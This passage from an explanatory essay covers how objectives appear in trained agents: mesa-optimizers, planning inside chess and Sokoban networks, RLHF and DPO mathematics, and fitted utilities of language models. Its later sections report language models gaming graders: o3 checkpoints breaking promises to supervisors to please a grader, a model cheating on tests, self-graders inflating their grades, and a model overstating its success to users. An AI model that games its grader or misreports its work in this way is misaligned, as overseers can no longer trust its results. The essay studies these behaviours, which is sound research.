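Users also usually compute z from a sample of states and their rewards. Suppose a serious accident occurs in one state out of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 states would contain no accident 90% of the time, and the accident's penalty, however large, would then not affect z. A planner with a complete reward table would take the penalty into account.

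### Meta Motivo and one-step training

Meta Motivo applies this method to a simulated human body with 24 parts. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) explains that forward-backward training alone tends to collapse into a few poor policies if z is small and the data cover too few situations. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) also describes the method's limitations as a major obstacle to using it in humanoid robots.

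Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added recordings of human movement. A separate network learns to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent is trained to make them hard to distinguish. Its policy maximizes

F(s, a, z) · z + α · H(s, a, z)

where H estimates how closely its future movement will resemble the recordings and α sets how much this matters. After training, users can give Meta Motivo a reward, a pose to reach or a motion to copy, and the program turns each of these into a z. For a pose, z is simply B of that pose. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo is competitive with methods trained for individual tasks and better than the general-purpose methods they compared it with.

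The user's reward only partly shaped the policy, however. Suppose an odd crawl earns 10 under the reward and an ordinary walk earns 9, but the resemblance term adds 2 for walking and nothing for crawling. The agent will have learned to walk. A user can replace z at any time, but removing the preference for human-like movement would require retraining.

Forward-backward training also has a circular step, since F has to predict the behavior of policies that are chosen using F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version that learns F and B only for the policy that produced the training data, then uses them to derive a policy for each z. This gives F a fixed target. However, the agent evaluates each action as if it would return to that policy afterwards, so it can improve on the policy but may not find the best one for the new reward.

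### How far learning and a replaceable objective can be combined

A planner given a new reward table uses its model to work out the consequences of the new objective. KataGo and Leela do this only within the part of the game they search, and a forward-backward agent does not do it at all, because it prepared its policies during training. The objective of each of these agents can be replaced within some range. They should adapt well if the new objective reweights things they already predict and if good behavior under it resembles behavior they have learned about. A modest change in KataGo's score weight meets both conditions. Setting Leela to treat every draw as a loss meets only the first, since good play may then look quite different from the games it learned from.

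Comparing an agent that has been given a new objective with one trained for that objective alone shows the limits of this approach. Meta Motivo's comparison with task-specific methods is one such test. For Leela, the developers could set DrawScore to −1 and compare the program's play as White with that of a network from their earlier test run, which played only Armageddon games. These tests matter because the agents will still act when given objectives they cannot pursue well. In Meta Motivo, every z selects some policy, and Leela will choose a move for any draw value its user enters, even when the probabilities used to choose that move no longer apply.

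## Can a network pursue a goal without a written search?

Leela still plays good chess if a user switches off its tree search and lets the network pick each move directly. Nobody programmed the network to compare moves, but it may have learned to do so during training. Researchers have studied networks that play chess or solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found good evidence that some of them plan. The evidence that these networks score their plans by an objective of their own is weaker.

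### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behavior alone cannot show that a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. By the same definition, the calculating van program is a very small optimizer, while the list program is not, even though it makes the same choices.

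Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible network weights for ones that earn a high reward or a low loss. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a smaller agent hidden inside it. They distinguish three objectives:

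- The base objective is the training objective.
- The mesa-objective is what the network's own search uses to score options. It would be an explicit utility that the network learned.
- The behavioral objective is whatever the network appears to pursue, which makes it an as-if utility. Even a bottle cap has one.

Developers choose only the base objective. A mesa-objective may produce the same behavior as the base objective during training but different behavior afterwards, which is one way goal misgeneralization could arise. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two objectives match. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the developers want.

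To show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, researchers would have to establish that it represents future moves, compares alternatives, and scores them by an objective it represents. A network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. It might represent a later move only because the position resembles one in which that move usually follows. It might also compare two plans by how familiar they are, without evaluating how well they would turn out.

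### Chess from predicted values

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to evaluate chess moves. It has 270 million parameters. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The network receives a position and one move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate. A short program plays by running the network on each legal move and picking the move with the highest expected value.

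This player reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and that humans often resign lost positions that it might have failed to win. They also held a tournament among programs, with the following results.

| Player | How it chooses | Tournament rating |
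|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | Highest move probability | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero's network | Best value one move ahead | 1,992 |
| Leela's network | Highest move probability | 2,292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Best value one move ahead | 2,299 |
| Leela's network | Best value one move ahead | 2,418 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Search | 2,711 |
| Leela | Tree search with 400 simulations | 2,858 |

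Chess programs that search remain much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from an April 2026 list of chess programs, though these cannot be compared directly with Lichess ratings.

The program around Ruoss and colleagues' network compares every legal move by an explicit score, though people often describe the network as playing without search. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the whole player is therefore an optimizer that looks one move ahead. The network itself scores one move at a time and does not receive the alternatives as input. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, with no comparison in the surrounding code. In a test with small networks, this version solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that predicts values. Further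 tests suggested that most of the gap comes from the amount of training data, since each position supplies only one best move but about 30 values.

The value-based player sometimes failed to finish won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took, and the highest of the 128 ranges covers everything above about 99.2%. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Since it had no memory of its previous choice, it might have switched to a different winning plan on the next move, and then to another. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this with a written rule. If the five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the player makes whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest.

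In this player, the network outputs the evaluation and the code makes the comparison, so neither requires a special experiment to find. It is still an open question whether the network looks ahead internally to produce its scores.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela's move probabilities come directly from its network, so any comparison behind them must happen inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

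Leela's network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They made a small change to the position that spoils the solution and ran the network on the changed board. They then copied the numbers for a single square from that run into a run on the original board. If the network's choice depends on the information stored for that square, the correct first move should become less likely.

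In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the one with the largest effect lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for these two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. It predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

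These results show that in difficult tactical positions the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two good solutions. The network gives each solution a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if the network weighs the two first moves partly by what follows them. Cruz also found traces of moves as late as the seventh, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. He cautions that his methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Neither study identified a score by which the network ranks the lines.

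### Solutions the network finds and discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favors the correct move but the full network plays another. The network still shows signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solves.

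The network's value output usually rates the solution higher as well. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move it had chosen, and it gave the correct move the better value 97.0% of the time. A program that compared these values, like the one Ruoss and colleagues used, would therefore nearly always have ranked the solution above the network's choice. The move probabilities come from a different output, which does not use these values.

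Most of the discarded solutions involve giving up a piece, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe moves too strongly. They tested this by adjusting the numbers in a late layer to make the network less likely to play moves that reduce the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

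The preference for safe moves affects which move the network chooses, and researchers can adjust it, but it is hardly an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It favors a kind of move that usually works, even when that move gives up a win. The preference does not come from a fault in the training objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training targets, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. These positions had probably never come up in training, so the network favored the kind of move that had worked in other positions.

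### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues, in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), designed a network with memory that runs several rounds of computation before each move. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave it no planner or model of the game. The network plays better with extra rounds before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that such a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

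In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player will step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

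To check that the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They used the probes to find numbers to add to its memory, some to mark the short route as never used and others to direct the network toward the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when the routes were for the player and 80.6% when they were for a box. With numbers taken from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

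This is strong evidence that the network represents plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker and comes from examples. In some levels, the network first represents a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

### How the network compares plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that does the comparing. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%.

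The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. On each round of computation, it extends these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they join.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead away from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher number survives.

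To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. The network briefly represented both paths before the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. This intervention shows that the network compares alternatives. They found the same mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

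Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in these channels also work somewhat like a value function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the option with the higher number. But the numbers leave out part of the reward. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so a ten-step route should be worth 0.5 less than a five-step route to the same target, and the channels don't show this difference. The network still tends to take the shorter route because its marks spread only a few squares per round, so the two ends of a short path usually meet first and suppress the alternative. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

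They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function, and that it settles whether a mesa-optimizer can be an agent. The case for a learned search is strong, but the case for an explicitly represented objective is weaker, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, and they don't include the preference for short routes. The numbers represent an evaluation, but no one has yet shown that they contain an objective that could be replaced. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the network's route, and most of Taufeeque and colleagues' interventions changed its next move. A more direct test would alter the network's internal record of where the targets are and check whether it pushes boxes to the new locations across many levels.

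### Is search the right test?

One objection to Hubinger and colleagues' definition is that it is too narrow. A network that never searched could still steer toward the same result in a wide range of situations if training had given it enough good rules. If that result were harmful, it would matter little that the network had not compared alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They worry about systems that push consistently toward an unsafe outcome. They assume that systems which search will do so, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

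One argument for the definition is that a test based only on results would count the bottle cap as an optimizer. There is also reason to expect a system that searches to pursue its objective in unfamiliar situations, because it works out its behavior from the objective each time. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of a jam, the calculating van program can choose a route, but the list program has no entry for 20%. The Sokoban network slightly supports this argument. Its preference for short routes depends on how quickly paths happen to grow, not on a stored cost, and this is the preference researchers managed to reverse.

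The reply explains why search matters, but it does not show that search is the only way to pursue a goal reliably. Leela's discarded solutions also suggest that search is not sufficient, since a network can look ahead, find the winning move and then play something else. Researchers therefore need to test behavior in new situations as well as look for a search. Bush and colleagues did this in part by giving their network levels with more boxes and targets than in training, and levels in which walls appeared or vanished partway through. They describe examples in which the network still formed workable plans.

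## Where is the utility in training a language model?

Researchers who look for an objective inside a Sokoban network know what its training rewarded, but a language model is trained in several stages, each with its own objective. These objectives are all written in the training code, but the system that answers a user normally contains none of them, so calling one of them the model's utility function can be misleading.

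### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In the first stage, pretraining, it does this for a vast amount of existing text. Its loss at each position is

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that outputs these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1% has an average loss of 1.39. The loss is therefore lower for matching the frequencies in the text than for putting nearly all the probability on the most likely token.

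When the model generates text, nobody can compute this loss, because the correct next token doesn't exist yet. A short program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program doesn't compare how good possible continuations would be, although the network may have learned to make such comparisons internally, as Leela's network seems to have done. We can also treat the scores behind the probabilities as utilities, but that is only an as-if description until someone tests it.

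Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, with the same loss. This changes which text the model imitates, but the loss is again used only during training.

### Reward models

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the language model writes pairs of answers and people pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these picks. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula turns these numbers into a probability:

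P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The formula predicts that people will prefer an answer 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect these probabilities, so the comparisons cannot show whether a good poem should get a higher reward than a good recipe.

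A reward model can serve as an explicit utility when the system runs. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. If we swap in a different reward model, the program immediately chooses by the new one, though only among the N answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested this method with up to 128 answers per prompt and called it impractical for ordinary use because it takes too much computation.

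Developers more often train the language model with the reward model, then leave the reward model out of the finished system. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF also uses the reward model to train a value function. AlphaZero uses its value estimates to choose every move, but a language model normally writes its answer without using a value function.

### The penalized optimum

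The language model's policy π gives each possible answer a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward, but the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, or reference policy, πref. For a single prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / πref(y)]

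The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, we first combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (πref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

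π*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for three possible answers with β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Product | New probability |
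|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

C has the highest reward, but B is now the most likely answer because the reference policy rarely gave C. With β = 0.5, the probability of C would rise to 0.66. With β = 5, it would be only 0.13, close to its probability under the reference policy.

An agent with r as its utility function would always answer C. The optimal policy does so only a third of the time, so it does not maximize expected reward. Including the penalty doesn't give us a utility function for answers either. The optimal policy has a J of 0.77, while always answering A, B or C has a J of −0.51, −0.20 or −0.30. The optimal policy is a lottery over these answers, yet its J is higher than that of any single answer. Expected utility can't work this way, because an average is never higher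 than the largest value in it. J therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It scores whole policies and gives some randomness value for its own sake.

Training only approximates π*. The finished model consists of the adjusted weights and does not take r, β or πref as separate inputs. To change the reward or the penalty, developers have to retrain the model.

### From the policy back to the rewards

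We can also run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / πref(y)] + β log Z

For the three answers, the first term is −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z, which is 0.77, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Someone who has both policies but doesn't know Z can recover the rewards up to an additive constant. If she doesn't know β either, she can't determine their scale, since rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 2 produce the same policy.

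Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this inversion to train a language model without first training a reward model. They substitute the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so β log Z cancels, leaving

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / [1 + exp(h(y₂) − h(y₁))]

where h(y) = β log[π(y) / πref(y)]. Training adjusts π itself to make people's picks probable. At the start, π equals πref, so every h is zero and the formula predicts a 50% chance for each answer. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and it is larger if h ranks the pair wrongly. The penalty has not disappeared. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the reference model builds it into the loss.

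Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard reinforcement learning method.

### "Secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula equals h for some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore represent the same human preferences as a separate reward model. This does not mean that the finished language model computes this reward or tries to increase it.

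The formula cannot show that, because it assigns a reward to every policy. Take any policy π that gives nonzero probability to the same answers as πref, and define r(y) as β log[π(y) / πref(y)]. Then πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y), Z is 1, and π is optimal for r. Suppose a bug in the training code leaves the model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the three answers. With β = 1, the formula gives rewards of −1.10, 0.85 and 0, and the faulty model is optimal for them. The twitching robot's utility function was constructed in the same way, but without a reference policy.

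The recovered reward also depends on the reference policy. C has the highest reward if we compare the optimal policy in the table with the original reference, but B does if we compare the same policy with one that gives all three answers equal probability. The reward describes how two models differ, and a user normally runs only one of them.

The description has more content for a model trained with DPO, because people's choices shaped h. We can test whether h also predicts comparisons that were not in the training data. The faulty model would probably fail this test. Success would show that training moved the model's probabilities in line with people's preferences, but not that the model represents an evaluation of its possible answers. Showing that would require experiments on the network itself.

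### Checkable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. Developers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The update strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its distance from that average, which is 0.75 for the two successes and 0.25 for the six failures.

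This kind of training has become central to recent models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, write that AI companies are still massively scaling up reinforcement learning and use it extensively for coding. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), has heard that more RLVR is the main difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and its predecessors. A critic replying to the essay says developers also use language models to grade answers against written criteria, so training can reward answers that a program can't check.

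A language model normally runs without the grader after training. But a coding model can often run a user's tests, so it may have a score much like the one it was trained on while it works. The tests are then part of its environment, and they act as its objective only to the extent that it chooses its actions to pass them. A model can also pass a test without doing what the user wanted.

### Turner's argument about reward

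In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against expecting a trained model to pursue reward, although it might do so even if the reward is absent. He notes that a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes the network's weights and so makes some behavior more likely. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above everything else. He counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

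Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens the decisions the robot is making at those moments, which are about trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened decisions aimed at the button. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button, and less trash would get put away.

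One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting trash away. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim to maximize it.

This reply is weaker if training sometimes rewards something other than doing the task. A policy that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will then score higher than one that does the task, and training should gradually favor it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an extreme case where a model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. The model earns more by always giving itself the top grade than by grading honestly, and its grades did become inflated in the experiments. Turner accepts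 that if an agent happens to press its reward button early in training, it will become more likely to press it again. But inflating grades could be a habit that reward strengthened, so it doesn't show that the model values reward.

Another objection is that choosing actions can itself involve tracking reward, even after training ends. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions, and an agent whose training has stopped does only the latter. But suppose we train a network with memory on many two-lever games, let the winning lever change from time to time, and include past payoffs in the network's input. It can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can still do so once its weights are frozen. In 2023, Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for RLHF, but these methods can train this network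 too. So knowing how rewards change the weights isn't enough to tell us what the trained system pursues.

Turner also wrote that he had not analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This matters because such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders. It can reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores.

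### Models that reason about their graders

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined checkpoints (saved versions) of the company's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight beyond what the task describes, became more common during this stage, even in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

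Later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. In ordinary use, it appeared in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses that OpenAI sampled. When the model misbehaved, the researchers could not tell why from its written reasoning. A model might also mention its grader without acting on the thought, or act on the thought without writing it down.

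Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models behaved. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

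| Checkpoint of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that read only about the grader's preference might have inferred that its developers shared it, and followed it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. In coding tests about harmless style choices, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

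In a planner's terms, the documents change the model's beliefs about which actions will earn approval, and its choices shift as they would if its utility were the grader's approval. Describing the model as if it had this utility is informative, because a model that had only memorized rewarded behavior should not respond so strongly to news about the grader. The result also counts against Turner's prediction, though not decisively. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant leaving the task undone, which is close to the choice Turner's test is designed to detect. However, only one kind of task was tested, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made the models more honest by drawing attention to promises. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the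 o3 that OpenAI released.

It is also unclear what the late checkpoint ultimately pursued. It might have valued the grader's approval for its own sake, or sought it to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that the results fit both explanations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training could also instill motives that resemble reward-seeking but carry different risks. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied o3 says, as a personal opinion, that "we can't tell what it is".

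The answer may also vary with the setting. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Nostalgebraist, who used the model almost daily, did not notice it cheating. He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is like a line in the van's list program. It persists even if it no longer brings reward, as when a model keeps overstating its success to a user who has asked it to stop. Flexible pursuit adapts when the way to get reward changes. His critic replies that models often exploit tests in everyday coding too, and cites the experiment by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that they adapt to the grader. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt this way in some settings, but thinks many everyday faults are reflexes.

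Evidence from inside a model could help separate the two. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, which represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation affects what the model does. But it may encode only that a grader is present. To be a represented evaluation, it would have to track how much approval the model expects from each option.

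## Do a language model's choices fit a utility function?

Researchers can't infer a language model's preferences from its training alone, so they also offer it many pairs of options and check whether a single utility function fits its choices. Because any behavior fits some utility function, they set the list of outcomes beforehand and test the function on choices they did not use to fit it. By this standard, a utility function fits language models' choices well when the options clearly differ, but much less reliably when they are close.

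### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the language model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. Because answers can vary, they usually asked each question ten times, and they also asked it with the options swapped. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs that the model seemed to like about equally and whose outcomes had rarely been compared.

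To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model of noisy comparisons named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the language model should choose x 76% of the time. If the means differ by 2, it should choose x 92% of the time.

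We measured the sailor's utilities with gambles, but these utilities come from how consistently one option is chosen over another. If a shopper always takes the slightly riper of two pears, the pears would be far apart on Thurstone's scale, even though she would risk almost nothing to get the riper one. Whether the fitted numbers also predict choices among gambles therefore has to be tested separately.

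### Results for 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models and compared their capability using scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for larger models. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the option that the model chose more often, whether the model chose it 55% or 95% of the time.

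They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. This rate depends partly on the outcomes being compared, because cycles are rare when the outcomes are as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid impact. Suppose instead that the utilities of three outcomes have means of 0, 0.5 and 1 and unit variances. The Thurstonian model predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen 64% of the time between neighbors and 76% of the time between the outer two, so if we sample one answer per pair, about 20% of such triples will form a cycle.

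To test for expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list. If $100 has a fitted utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. The average error shrank as models grew, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

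Another test used 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched a value function computed from the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, such as by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. This suggests the models' answers reflected where a situation usually leads.

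GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts later fit a hyperbolic curve much better than the exponential discounting used in reinforcement learning. The hyperbolic curve divides the value of a payment t months away by 1 + kt. With k = 0.1, a chooser takes $1,000 today over $1,150 in two months, but prefers $1,150 in 14 months to $1,000 in 12. If it could choose again after a year, it would switch to the $1,000. This utility function therefore ranks the same payments differently at different times, much as KataGo's utility function shifts with the predicted score.

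### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results concern how models trade one good against another. They asked about different quantities N of each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

If goods X and Y have the same slope a, N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when N/M = exp((bY − bX)/a). Calculated this way, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and that the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The same model's answers may deny such preferences if it is asked directly.

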